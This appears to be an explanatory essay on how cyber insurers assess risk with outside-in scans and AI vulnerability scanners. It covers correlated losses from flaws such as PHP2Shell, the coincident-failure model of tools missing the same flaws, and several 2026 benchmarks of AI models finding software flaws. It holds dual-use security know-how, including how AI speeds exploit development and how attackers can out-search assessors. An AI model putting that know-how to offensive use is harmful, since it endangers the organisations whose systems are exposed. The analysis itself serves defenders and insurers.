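Attackers can see what an insurer's outside-in scan sees, because the scan examines a company's systems from the internet. There is also some direct evidence that their tools are similar. Crashing a server is the easy first stage of attacking it through PHP2Shell, and Coalition's own scanner crashes servers in a controlled way to find out which customers are vulnerable. In November 2026 Coalition reported that its researchers had found thousands of AI hacking harnesses that criminals had left open to the internet. That doesn't establish that criminals choose victims by the weaknesses that lower a rating. If they do, insurers can use bad scores to identify the companies criminals are likely to target. The harder cases are companies with weaknesses that the insurer's scanner misses but a better one would find.

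### Accumulation

An insurer can absorb errors like these if they are unrelated, because premiums from many customers cover a loss on one. The difficulty is accumulation, the chance that one cause leads many customers to claim at once.

Take an insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 2% chance of a claim in a given year, which is close to the rate that Marsh McLennan measured. It should expect 20 claims a year on average. How far a typical year strays from 20 depends on whether the claims are related:

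variance = n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) r]

Here *n* is the number of customers, *p* is each one's chance of a claim, and *r* is the correlation between any two customers, which is 0 if a claim from one doesn't change the chance of a claim from the other, and 1 if they always claim together. The standard deviation, which measures the usual distance from the average, is the square root of the variance.

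If claims are independent, *r* is 0 and the variance is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 19.6. The standard deviation is about 4.4, so most years have between 11 and 29 claims. If *r* is instead 0.01, a value chosen only for illustration, the term in square brackets becomes 10.99, the variance rises to about 215 and the standard deviation to about 14.7. A correlation too small to notice between any two customers more than triples the standard deviation because 1,000 customers form almost 500,000 pairs.

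| Customers | Expected claims | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 4.4 | 14.7 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 14 | 141 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 44 | 1,401 |

Insurers normally reduce their risk by adding customers. If claims are independent, the standard deviation falls from 22% of expected claims at 1,000 customers to 2% at 100,000. If *r* is 0.01, it falls only from 73% to 70%, and adding more customers won't bring it below 70%.

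The formula gives the size of the swings but not their pattern. One pattern that fits *r* = 0.01 has about 17 claims in 19 years out of 20, and about 81 in the remaining year. The long-run average is still 20. If claims were independent, even 40 in one year would happen less than once in 10,000 years. An insurer with ten years of records would have a 60% chance of having seen no bad year. It might then take 17 as the true average and set its prices too low.

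Most of this correlation comes from customers running the same software, but scanners can affect how many of them learn of a flaw in time to fix it. Suppose the bad year's extra 64 claims come from 64 customers who all use one file-transfer program with a hidden flaw, and that any customer who gets a warning fixes it before the attack. If 64 different assessors check them, each with an independent 50% chance of spotting the flaw, about 32 customers, give or take four, get no warning and make a claim. If one scanner checks them all, with the same 50% chance, either nobody claims or all 64 do.

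The average is 32 claims in both cases, and the single scanner performs no worse than the 64 assessors, but the insurer's risk is very different. Real assessors fall somewhere between the two cases, since people and tools that work alike tend to miss the same things.

It is hard to measure how much insurers share a scanner. According to Marsh McLennan's 2022 paper, insurers responsible for more than half of the world's cyber premiums use Bitsight data, but Ning's results show that insurers can use data without relying on it. If insurers do come to rely on one supplier, its mistakes could affect several of them at once. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, would then find the same error in portfolios they had bought to balance one another.

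A 2024 audit of the core of PHP, which millions of sites share, underestimated how serious one flaw was, though no insurer was involved. Mihail Kirov, an engineer who worked on the audit, describes it in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*. The audit reported two flaws in the exact code behind PHP2Shell but classed one of them as only a crash. In 2026, three teams independently turned that flaw into a working attack within six weeks.

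### PHP2Shell as a test

When PHP2Shell became public in October 2026, AM Best, which rates the financial strength of insurers, called it a scenario that "has long worried cyber insurers" (Jones, 2026, *Insurance industry fears potential impacts from PHP2Shell*). Around 70% of websites run on PHP. The risk-analysis firm CyberCube adds that many products have PHP built in, where customers can't fix it and may not know it is there (quoted in Howard, 2026, *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers*).

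*PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm* (Hinton, 2026) reports that few claims had arrived by November 4, despite the millions of attempted attacks. Coalition's chief underwriting officer, Tiago Henriques, thinks the claims are only delayed. A criminal who gets into a server may wait weeks before stealing data or demanding a ransom, and the claim comes only then.

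Henriques also argues that the total may stay manageable because taking control of a server is much harder than crashing it, and an exploit built for one version and setup of PHP fails on the next. Most of the vulnerable servers in Coalition's scans run old versions spread over dozens of patch levels. This variety keeps *r* low in the formula even when everyone shares the same flaw. But AI may make it easier to adapt an exploit to each version, and the variety would then protect insurers less. The security training company OffSec points to researchers at Wiz who used AI to build in a week an exploit that would once have taken a top team months.

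The reinsurance broker Marsh Re attributes early losses to precautionary outages rather than break-ins, according to Cueto (2026), in *PHP2Shell shutdowns test cyber policy triggers*. Companies switched systems off to be safe and lost business while the systems were down. If insurers' own alerts prompt such shutdowns, even a scan with no errors can lead to many claims in the same week.

Insurers disagree about how serious the risk of correlated losses is. Coalition argues that the case for worry "proves too much", because the industry has already absorbed several events that hit many customers through shared software, including NotPetya in 2017 and the Log4j flaw. Losses were limited because not every company ran the affected software or exposed it to the internet, and attackers did not have enough skilled people to exploit it everywhere. Coalition admits that AI weakens this last protection,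 and that nobody knows how much strain the others can take.

Jeff Kulikowski of the insurer Westfield Specialty made a point similar to Snape's. When ransomware went from almost nothing to about 80% of cyber claims in 2016 and 2017, insurers had "a year of pain" and then changed their prices. That worked because ransomware kept producing claims they could learn from, whereas a rare event produces too few.

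The reinsurer Swiss Re is less confident. Its institute concluded in a September 2026 study that extreme accumulations of cyber losses are by definition more than private insurers can carry (Hinton, 2026, in *Swiss Re*). The insurer Beazley has bought more than $1 billion of protection against such events. Eling, Kartasheva and Ning (2024), in *The supply of cyber risk insurance*, trace the small size of the cyber insurance market partly to heavy tails, meaning that extreme losses are more common than a bell curve would predict, and partly to uncertainty about the odds. The worked example leaves out both problems, because it counts claims but not their cost and assumes that the insurer knows *p* and *r*.

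### Models that insurers cannot examine

Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, thinks AI is making those odds harder to learn. In June 2026 it published a report by Pocock, its global head of cyber security, about Anthropic's decision to give only selected partners access to Mythos. The fullest account is Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). Gallagher Re treats restricted models as a new category alongside open-source, open-weight and ordinary commercial ones. Insurers have to price the damage that such a model could do or fail to prevent, even though independent evaluators can't test it.

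Gallagher Re argues that testing alone would not be enough, because the standard tests are poorly suited to underwriting. They measure how often a model correctly answers fixed questions, some of which it may have seen in training, but an insurer needs to know how the model fails in use. The tests may also push developers towards models that behave alike, and they don't measure "whether those failures could be correlated across a portfolio", as Pocock put it to Reinsurance News. Gallagher Re concludes that insurers will be pricing uncertainty rather than risk, which usually means higher premiums, narrower cover or both.

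Most of this concerns companies that use AI and might be sued over its mistakes, but it applies to AI scanners with little change. An insurer may know that a scanner finds 80% of the flaws in a test set. To use the formula, it would also need to know whether the other 20% are scattered across its customers or concentrated in one program that hundreds of them run, and a single accuracy score can't show that.

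The complaint about access has weakened more than the complaint about tests. Gallagher Re itself cites a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos on the same hacking evaluations. Cost is also a modest obstacle, since one broad set of tests on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000. Insurers could start measuring now whether public models fail on the same cases.

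CyberCube (2026) notes that companies increasingly depend on a few providers of computing power, cloud services and AI models, so trouble at one provider could cause losses for many insured companies at once. It wants the firms that model insurers' catastrophe losses to include these dependencies. Scanners also depend on such providers. If several scanners run on the same provider's model, an outage or a bad update could affect all of them, and insurers would not have the separate checks they thought they had bought.

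### Underwriting the speed of repair

One proposal would make any single scan matter less. In *After Mythos* (a different article from Coalition's, despite the title), Hoffman and Uddagiri argue that every company will have serious flaws at some point, so insurers should prefer companies that fix them quickly. An insurer can estimate how quickly a company does this by scanning its systems repeatedly and timing how long a software version with a known flaw stays visible.

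Suppose ten serious flaws a year are found in the software that two companies use. A company that takes 87 days to fix each flaw will have about 2.4 unfixed on an average day, while one that takes a week will have about 0.2. Because a scan shows only the flaws open that day, the slow company can still pass by chance and the fast one can fail.

A senior official at Moody's told reporters that the median company it rates takes 87 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to Hinton. Coalition's *What's Old Is New Again* cites Verizon's finding that the median time to patch was nearly two weeks longer in 2026 than in 2024. Some policies already set a deadline, such as an add-on to Chubb's policies that gives customers 45 days to patch a published flaw. By then, the median company Moody's rates would have fixed fewer than half of the flaws that attackers are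 known to exploit.

Claims data give the proposal some support, as patching ranked first among the measures in one rating study and second in the other. Hoffman works for Bitsight and Uddagiri for Moody's, and the two firms jointly sell the kind of data the proposal requires. Measuring patching speed from outside also has the version-number problem, because a company that repairs its software without changing the number would seem never to have patched it.

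Fast patching also can't help before a patch exists. Amazon saw attempts to exploit PHP2Shell four days before the fix, according to the press report that Hinton cites, rather than the 12 hours in the investment newsletter's account. If the four-day figure is right, even a company that patched within an hour of the fix's release was exposed for days. Figures on the general trend also differ. Gallagher Re cites a fall in the average time to exploitation from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026, whereas Mandiant's average fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven days now, according to Hoffman and Uddagiri. The two series can't be measuring the same thing, but both show that companies have less time for repair.

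Hoffman and Uddagiri accept that fast attacks don't by themselves cause a catastrophe for insurers. Many customers must also share the vulnerable component and depend on it for their income. An insurer therefore needs to know what software its customers run as well as how fast they patch it. CyberCube would also consider how quickly each customer can get its business running again, which matters even when no patch exists. An outside-in scan can't measure that, so an insurer has to go back to the questionnaire or pay somebody to test the recovery plan.

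## Why two tools miss the same flaws

An insurer that pays several assessors spreads its risk only if they tend to miss different flaws. In *The Symmetry Problem*, an article for the British security company NCC Group, Van der Baan (2026) argued that AI tools will often miss the same flaws because attackers' and defenders' tools learned from the same public record.

### One public record of flaws

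The public record of flaws consists of CVE databases, reports that researchers filed for rewards, exploit archives, research papers and conference talks. A flaw enters it only if somebody found it, could demonstrate it and published it. The record therefore contains many flaws that work the same way everywhere, such as SQL injection, where text that a visitor types becomes part of a database command, but few that depend on how one particular application should behave, because these are hard to generalise.

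Van der Baan's main example is a missing ownership check. Suppose a customer of a web shop changes the order number in a web address and sees a stranger's order. The request is well formed and the server answers normally, so a scanner can't detect the flaw without the rule that customers may see only their own orders. A language model can probably infer that rule, since most shops have it, but not a rule specific to one business. If the attacker's tool and the defender's tool both fail to infer such a rule, they have a shared blind spot. A person who understands the business can still find the flaw.

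The evidence in the article fits this argument but is getting old. In 2025 the AI tool XBOW topped the American ranking on HackerOne, a platform where companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws. HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins said that business-logic flaws were "very hard for an AI to find". In 2024 all the confirmed flaws found by Google's AI scanner, Big Sleep, were memory-handling errors. Van der Baan also cites success rates of about 87% on documented flaws and 13% under realistic conditions, but took both figures second-hand from the website AppSec Santa.

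The Big Sleep result could also have happened because memory mistakes give a scanner a clear signal, whatever it learned from, and business-logic flaws do not. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the public record is the cause, a tool trained on other material should have different blind spots, but if the cause is the lack of a clear signal, every tool that searches by trial and error will struggle with the same flaws.

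Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, tested AI agents on business-logic flaws. They rebuilt 132 recently disclosed flaws as working applications and removed names, version numbers and other details that might let a model recognise the software. One flaw, from the log-management program Graylog, let a user create an access token for an administrator when they should only have been able to create tokens for their own account. Six agents tried each flaw once with the source code and once without, limited to 20 minutes and $5. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23% of its attempts. The score may understate the agents' ability, because an agent that found a different real flaw got no credit for it.

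For 20 of the flaws, Yang and colleagues then restored the software's name and version without revealing the flaw. The success rate rose from 21% to 41%. On one program, Copyparty, the agents went from succeeding in two of 12 attempts to succeeding in all 12. In almost a third of the runs with names restored, the agents referred to something they already knew about the software. This supports the argument about the public record and suggests that two AI tools would both do well on well-known programs and both do badly on a company's private code.

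The test included no ordinary flaws for comparison, so it can't show how much worse the agents are at business logic flaws than at others. Stronger models also exist, but OpenAI's safeguards blocked all 20 attempts to include GPT-6 Astra in a follow-up.

### The coincident-failure model

Engineers met a similar problem decades ago, when they tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and letting the programs vote on the answer. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 cases, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same case once in a million. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether such failures are independent, in which they ran 27 versions of one program, each by a different programmer, through a million test cases. Coincident failures, in which two or more programs or checks fail on the same case, were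 far more common than they would have been if the failures were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of multiversion software*, had already explained why this should happen. Some cases are hard for everybody, so if one program fails on a case, the next will probably fail on it too.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applied their model to AI that writes code and AI that checks it. For any piece of work, let *b* be the chance that the builder introduces a flaw and *t* the chance that the checker misses it. The chance that a flaw gets past both is

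P(escape) = E[b t] = E[b] E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E is the average over all the work. Cov, the covariance, is positive if the builder and the checker tend to do badly on the same pieces of work, zero if their weaknesses are unrelated, and negative if each tends to be strong where the other is weak.

Suppose half the work is routine, with *b* = 0.02 and *t* = 0.1, and half is difficult, with *b* = 0.2 and *t* = 0.6. The average of *b* is 0.11 and the average of *t* is 0.35, so multiplying them gives 3.9% as the share of work in which a flaw escapes. The true figure is 6.1%, because most flaws arise in the difficult work, where the checker is weakest. The difference between the two figures is the covariance of *b* and *t*.

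Ghanem proposes measuring the problem with the coincident-failure ratio, written ρ (rho):

ρ = P(escape) / [P(emit) × P(miss)]

P(emit) is how often the builder introduces a flaw, and P(miss) is how often the checker misses flaws that did not come from this builder. In the example, ρ is 0.061 / 0.0385, or about 1.6. The checker misses 55% of this builder's flaws but would miss only 35% of flaws spread evenly over the two kinds of work. A ratio of 1 means the two fail independently, and a ratio below 1 means the checker misses a smaller share of this builder's flaws than of other flaws.

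Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that a ratio below 1 is possible when people deliberately use different methods. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, extended this to searching one program for faults, using data from a railway signalling experiment as an illustration. Students looked for eight faults planted in each of two programs; 27 read the code and 36 ran tests. The proportion of students who missed each fault can be used to calculate what a pair of students would both miss on average. Two code readers would both miss 24.4% of the faults, two testers 30.6%, and a reader and a tester 18.9%. The last figure is slightly below the 20.6% expected from independence, even though the testers were worse than the readers on average.

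Littlewood and colleagues also proved that using one method twice never does better than it would if the two uses were independent. A fault that survives the first search is probably hard for that method to detect. The same reasoning applies to repeated passes of an AI scanner. If two uses of one method would leave as many faults as two uses of another, using each method once leaves fewer.

### What two tools can have in common

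Ghanem lists six things that can make the mistakes of two AI tools coincide.

| What the tools share | What it does to their mistakes | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Gives them the same idea of normal code and exposes them to the same poisoned data | Ask developers to disclose overlaps, or plant markers in public sources |
| Model lineage, such as a common base model | Makes their errors nearly identical, so an input that fools one also fools the other | Measure ρ on known flaws |
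| Training procedure and vendor | Gives them common habits, such as favouring code like their own | Measure ρ across vendors and hide who wrote the code |
| Harness, prompts and connected tools | Repeats one configuration mistake everywhere | Audit the configuration |
| Method of checking | Gives learned tools weak points that fuzzers and proofs do not have | Measure ρ for each type of flaw |
| The standard they check against | Lets a mistake in the specification past every check | Have the owner of the requirement review it |

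An assessor who switches to another vendor's model changes the training procedure and probably the lineage, but both models may have learned from the same public code and may run in the same harness. Lineage can also be hard to determine from outside, since a commercial scanner may be an adapted version of an open-weight model that criminals use directly.

Ghanem hypothesises that AI builders, defenders and testers from one source fail together, but reports no new experiment. The evidence so far concerns pairs of tools or sets of programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents, using models from several vendors and three programming languages. At least two programs failed together in 429 of a million test cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed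 independently. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, so changing the vendor or the language would not remove them.

### When an attacker and an assessor share a tool

If a builder and a checker make the same mistakes, more flaws escape. Shared mistakes between an assessor and an attacker instead reduce the immediate harm, because the attacker can't exploit a flaw that it has also missed. The calculation here extends the coincident-failure model to this second case. It isn't taken from any of the papers above, and its numbers are invented.

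Let *a* be the chance that the attacker finds a flaw and *m* the chance that the assessor misses it. Assume that the owner repairs everything the assessor finds before the attacker starts. Exposure is then the share of flaws that the assessor misses and the attacker finds:

exposure = E[a m] = E[a] E[m] + Cov(a, m)

Suppose a system has 100 flaws. In one pass, the assessor's tool finds each of 50 flaws with probability 0.9 and each of the other 50 with probability 0.1. It finds 50 flaws on average, whichever tool the attacker uses.

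| Attacker | Assessor | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Same tool, one pass | One pass | 0.09 |
| Unrelated tool that finds every flaw half the time, one pass | One pass | 0.25 |
| Tool with the opposite strengths, one pass | One pass | 0.41 |
| Same tool, four passes | One pass | 0.20 |
| Same tool, four passes | Four passes | 0.11 |

If the attacker and the assessor use the same tool, and it finds an easy flaw with probability 0.9, the chance that the assessor misses the flaw and the attacker finds it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The chance is the same for a hard flaw that the tool finds with probability 0.1. The attacker can find a flaw that the assessor missed only because the tool's results vary by chance between runs. If both sides ran a rule-based scanner with identical rules, the attacker would find nothing that the assessor had missed.

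An attacker with the opposite strengths finds the flaws that are hard for the assessor to find with probability 0.9. The assessor misses those flaws with probability 0.9, so the chance that the assessor misses one and the attacker finds it is 0.81. For the other half of the flaws that chance is 0.01, so the average across all flaws is 0.41.

More passes help the attacker mainly with the hard flaws. Four passes raise the chance of finding one from 0.1 to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, and exposure more than doubles to 0.20. If the assessor also makes four passes, exposure falls back to 0.11. It stays below 0.125 whenever the two sides make the same number of passes. Ten attacker passes against a single assessor pass raise exposure to 0.34, and it approaches 0.5 as the attacker continues. A shared tool therefore protects against attackers who make about as many passes as the assessor, but much less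 against those who make many more. Assessors usually have a budget for each customer, so an attacker who wants one particular target can keep going after the assessor has stopped.

The shared tool also makes the system look safer than it is. After the owner repairs the 50 flaws from the first pass, a second pass finds only about nine of the remaining 50. A tool with the opposite strengths would find about 41.

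Exposure is an average over flaws, but one flaw can be enough for a break-in. In a smaller system with 20 flaws and an exposure of 0.09, the lowest in the table, the chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw that the assessor missed is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85%.

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) makes a similar point with an imagined tester who does ten million hours of testing a year. After a year the tester has found 100,000 flaws and the attacker has found one, yet the tester has only a 10% chance of having found the attacker's flaw. Anderson's reason was that "different testers find different bugs". This is less true when both sides use similar AI tools, so the tester is more likely to find the attacker's flaw, but only if the attacker relies on those tools.

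An attacker can also invalidate the assumption that flaws are split evenly between easy and hard. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the same model to pairs of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of attack. They recommended measuring each detector separately for every type of attack, because attackers decide which types are common. Likewise, an attacker who knows that an assessor's tool is weak on business logic can search only there, which makes the average over all flaws a poor measure of the danger.

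### Making the second check different

The assessor's second pass is more useful with a different tool. In the example, if the assessor makes both passes with the original tool, exposure is 0.045 to an attacker who makes one pass with that tool, and 0.37 to an attacker who makes one pass with a tool that has the opposite strengths. If the assessor uses each tool once instead, exposure is 0.045 to either attacker.

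Real models differ much less than this. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI reviews of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written and that contained 150 planted errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 43%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52%, which was not significantly different from the mixed pair's result. The mixed pair may therefore have found more errors than two Claude reviews because GPT-5.4 was a better reviewer, rather than because it was a different model. The study was small, and most of the errors were not security flaws.

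An assessor needs a second tool that is good as well as different from the first. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) describes a pair of programs, one written by a person and one by a small open-weight model, that appeared to improve reliability by a factor of 2.9 million. Nearly all the reliability came from the person's program. The model's program failed so often and so randomly that its failures seldom matched the person's.

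Measurement can help with that choice. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared the outputs of 38 models and found that a measure of how similarly two models produce text predicts whether they make the same mistakes, even after accounting for ability. Ghanem recommends measuring ρ for each type of flaw and again whenever a vendor updates a model. The test flaws must stay secret, because an attacker who learns them can prepare for them.

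Combining models also has a drawback for scanners that it does not have for programs that vote. Ron and colleagues found that letting three AI-written programs vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases. But a majority vote among scanners would discard a flaw that only one of them had found, the kind a second scanner is meant to catch. If the assessor keeps every finding instead, the false alarms add up too, and somebody has to triage them.

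Unlike AI scanners, fuzzers and rule-based scanners don't rely on what a model has learned to treat as normal code. A fuzzer reports a crash regardless of who wrote the program, but it won't detect a data leak that doesn't cause a crash. When an AI scanner runs the fuzzer, the model chooses which code to test, so the fuzzer may miss some of the flaws the model misses.

A different kind of tool can also catch fewer flaws. *Broken by Default* (2026) examined flaws in AI-written code that a formal solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, had proved to be real. CodeQL, a widely used rule-based scanner, caught none of 90, while the models that had written the code caught 70 of 89 when asked to review it. The comparison covers only flaws that the solver could prove, so it does not show how well the scanner or the models would detect others.

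Formal proof is the most independent kind of check. It shows mathematically that a program does what a written specification requires, and the operating-system kernel seL4 has such a proof. A proof still depends on the specification and on assumptions about the hardware and the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code. If nobody wrote down that a discount code works only once per order, a program that lets a customer use it ten times can still be proved to meet its specification.

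Missing rules are a problem for AI scanners as well. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the agent most often failed because it did not work out which users should be barred from which actions, which accounted for 35% of failed attempts. Writing down the shop's rules for the scanner may therefore help a shop owner more than buying a second model, though the study did not test this.

Human testers can ask the owner what the rules are, and van der Baan considers human judgement irreplaceable in security testing. NCC Group sells such testing, but the model supports this view as long as people and machines find different things difficult. Ghanem doubts that this difference will last if people work closely with AI. In one experiment that Ghanem cites, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more confident that it was secure. Testers who start from an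 AI scanner's report may likewise look where the scanner looked. Ghanem therefore proposes that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. An insurer that pays for a human test to complement its scans should ask the testers to work in the same order.

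## How far AI models find and miss the same flaws

Three benchmarks from the second half of 2026 show how often AI models find and miss the same flaws in real software. In each, several models searched the same programs, so anyone can check which models found which flaws.

### Ten models and 95 flaws

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive models, half of them open-weight, on 95 flaws with CVEs from eight open-source projects, including curl and OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the web's traffic. The models examined versions of the code that still had the flaws. Each made four passes with a short briefing on how the code worked and four without. A model got credit for a flaw only if its report identified the same faulty code, cause, method of attack and harm as the CVE. Another model, GPT-5.6 terra, judged the reports without being told which model had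 written them.

With the briefing, the best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the flaws in four passes, and the weakest, Mistral Small 4, found 38. All ten models found the same 21 flaws and missed the same 11.

Chance would produce far less agreement. If the models' successes were independent, the expected number of flaws found by all ten would be 95 times the product of their success rates:

95 × (65/95) × (62/95) × … × (38/95) ≈ 0.2

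The same calculation with their miss rates gives about 0.03 flaws missed by all ten. The real figures are more than a hundred times larger.

Part of the gap exists because some code is harder to check. The median model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript code, 63% in PHP and 31% in C, the language used for OpenSSL and curl. Nine of the 11 flaws that every model missed were in C. The middle column of the table shows the total when the calculation is done separately for each language, treating all ten models as equal to the median one.

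| Flaws | Expected if independent, all code together | Expected if independent, language by language | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by all ten models | 0.2 | 3 | 21 |
| Missed by all ten models | 0.03 | 1 | 11 |

Most of the gap remains, but programming language is a crude measure of difficulty. Larger files were also harder, even among those in C, and flaws within one file can differ greatly in difficulty. If 21 flaws were obvious to any competent reader, ten models with nothing in common would all find them. The calculation therefore rules out independence, but it can't show whether the models miss the same flaws because they learned from the same data or because those flaws are hard to see.

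An assessor needs to know whether language models miss a flaw because it is hard to find by any method or only because of their training. In the second case, a fuzzer or a human tester might find it quickly. Simecek and colleagues tested only language models. Running a fuzzer on the code containing the 11 flaws that every model missed would be a first step towards finding out.

Some of the shared misses came from the information the models received. All ten models missed the same 11 flaws with the briefing and the same 16 without it. The model that wrote the briefing could search the rest of the project up to three times, and Simecek and colleagues suspect that the evidence for many flaws in C code lies outside the files the models received. The average model's gain from the briefing was small enough to be chance.

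AI models also differ in which flaws they tend to find or miss. Simecek and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the chance of finding a flaw depends only on the scanner's strength and the flaw's difficulty. Repeated passes by one scanner over the same flaw agreed with each other more than the statistical model predicts. An AI model that has missed a flaw once is therefore more likely to miss it again than its overall strength suggests, which is a reason to try a different one.

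Everyone who wrote the benchmark worked for or with AISLE, a company that sells AI scanning, and AISLE's own scanner had found all 95 flaws. The list therefore leaves out flaws that no AI can find, so 11 in 95 probably understates how often every model would miss a flaw in ordinary software. The models also received the one to seven files that contained each flaw, typically about 900 lines in total, whereas a real scanner has to decide where to look in a whole project.

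Other features of the test could make the models look more alike than competing products are. All ten ran in the same harness with the same prompts, so they were in effect ten versions of one scanner. The CVEs were public and may have been in some models' training data. AISLE has published the flaws and the raw results, so others can check its choice of flaws and its scoring.

### Another model or another pass

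Simecek and colleagues concluded that "diversity beats repetition". One pass by each of the four leading models found 68 flaws on average, while four passes by the best model found 65. The difference is small, and they describe the comparison as exploratory.

Both figures are well below what independent passes would find. On average, one pass finds about 68% of what the same model finds in four, so the four leading models would average about 41 flaws per pass. Four independent passes at that rate would find about 85. All forty passes with the briefing, four by each of the ten models, together found 84.

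Cost is a better argument for mixing models. Twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while the best model's four passes cost $128. However, the models produced between three and four distinct reports for every listed flaw they found. Somebody has to read the extra reports, and nobody checked whether they described real flaws.

Attackers can get the same prices. A criminal who can afford to run one model once can usually afford to run several models a few times, and can skip most of the triage.

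### Searching Windows without hints

The file hints matter less than they might seem to. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models search 12 parts of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Microsoft distributes these parts only as machine code. Each model had a tool that turns machine code into more readable code, a debugger and a virtual computer to experiment on, but no hint of where any flaw was. Each model could write up to three million tokens, or pieces of text, for each part.

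The researchers counted a flaw only if the model supplied a program that crashed a fresh copy of Windows. GPT-6 Sol then judged whether the model's explanation matched the crash and whether the model had already reported the same flaw.

The models found 248 flaws, counting a flaw once for each model that found it. GPT-6 Sol found 116, Claude Opus 5 found 56, and the weakest model found four. Of the 248 findings, 110 still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later. These 110 came from 70 distinct flaws, only 16 of which were found by more than one model.

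This is much less overlap than in HoF-Bench. The 12 parts contain about 90,000 functions, or separate blocks of code, so the models may have found different flaws partly because they read different code. They also missed flaws in code they had inspected. In 77 of the 110 cases, another model had inspected the faulty function within the number of tokens the successful model took to report the flaw, but never reported a unique bug there. In one case, all six other models had opened the function within their first 58,000 tokens, and GLM 5.3 reported the flaw after about 600,000.

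A model that opened a function may have only glanced at it while following something else, or may have suspected a flaw and failed to produce a crash. GLM 5.3 caused 76 crashes in about 12,600 experiments, while GPT-6 Sol caused 431 in about 13,300. Some of the 77 cases therefore reflect differences in skill more than differences in what the models notice. The flaw that GLM found is harder to explain by skill, because GLM was one of the weaker models.

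These results mean that a record of which code a scanner has read gives an assessor poor evidence that the code is safe. Across all the Windows tests, the number of functions a model inspected was almost unrelated to the number of flaws it found.

Running the same model again also changed the results a great deal. In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues made 11 complete runs of GPT-6 Sol over all 12 parts, using different sets of tools, and found 125 distinct flaws that still worked in the newer version of Windows. In the first experiment, a single run of Sol had found 46, and the six other models together had added only 24. The extra runs of Sol cost $27,500, compared with about $21,700 for the six other models. When one model is much stronger than the rest, repeating it may therefore be better value than running the others, although some of the gain came from the different tools.

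The seven models' findings still overlapped more than chance would produce. The two experiments together showed that at least 146 of these flaws exist. If each model had found as many of them as it did, but independently of the others, the seven would have found about 83 distinct flaws, but they found 70. The true number of flaws is almost certainly higher than 146, which would raise the expected figure and widen the gap. The overlap was concentrated in 16 flaws, which were found by three or four models each on average, while the other 54 were each found by only one.

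Kim and colleagues also compared the findings with 228 flaws that Microsoft fixed between January and September 2026. The seven models together found 58 of them and missed the other 170, about three in four. Unlike the flaws in HoF-Bench, these were not limited to flaws that an AI scanner had already found. The models may be able to find many of the missed flaws with a larger budget, because GPT-6 Sol found 43 of the 116 flaws it found in the last million tokens of its budget.

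OpenAI funded the experiments with a grant, and its model GPT-6 Sol found the most flaws and also acted as judge. In tests on reports with known answers, Claude Opus 5 reached almost the same verdicts as Sol. A larger weakness is that each model searched each part of Windows only once in the main comparison, so a model that missed a flaw might have found it on another attempt.

### Business-logic flaws

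Yang and colleagues tested six agents on 132 business-logic flaws. Counting attempts with and without the source code, at least one agent solved 63 of the flaws, and two or more agents solved 43 of those 63. No agent solved the remaining 69.

Each agent solved 28 flaws on average. The table compares the results with what would happen if six agents each solved 28 flaws independently.

| Agents that solved the flaw | Flaws observed | Flaws expected if independent |
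|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 32 |
| One | 20 | 51 |
| Two | 13 | 34 |
| Three | 9 | 12 |
| Four or more | 21 | 3 |

If the agents' failures had been independent of one another, 32 flaws would have gone unsolved, fewer than half the actual number. Paying for a sixth agent after five have failed is therefore less worthwhile than the agents' individual success rates suggest.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.2 come from different companies, but they had the largest overlap between any two agents, at 25 flaws. Claude Opus 4.8 has the same developer as Sonnet and was the most successful agent overall, but it shared fewer solved flaws with Sonnet than GLM did. An assessor who switches vendors may therefore not get an independent opinion.

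The AI models probably missed some of the 69 unsolved flaws through bad luck. Yang and colleagues retried ten of them, raising the limits for each attempt from 20 minutes and $5 to an hour and $50 and adding a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 139 attempts that the developers' safeguards didn't block, eight succeeded, solving three of the ten flaws. Five of the eight would have fitted within the original limits.

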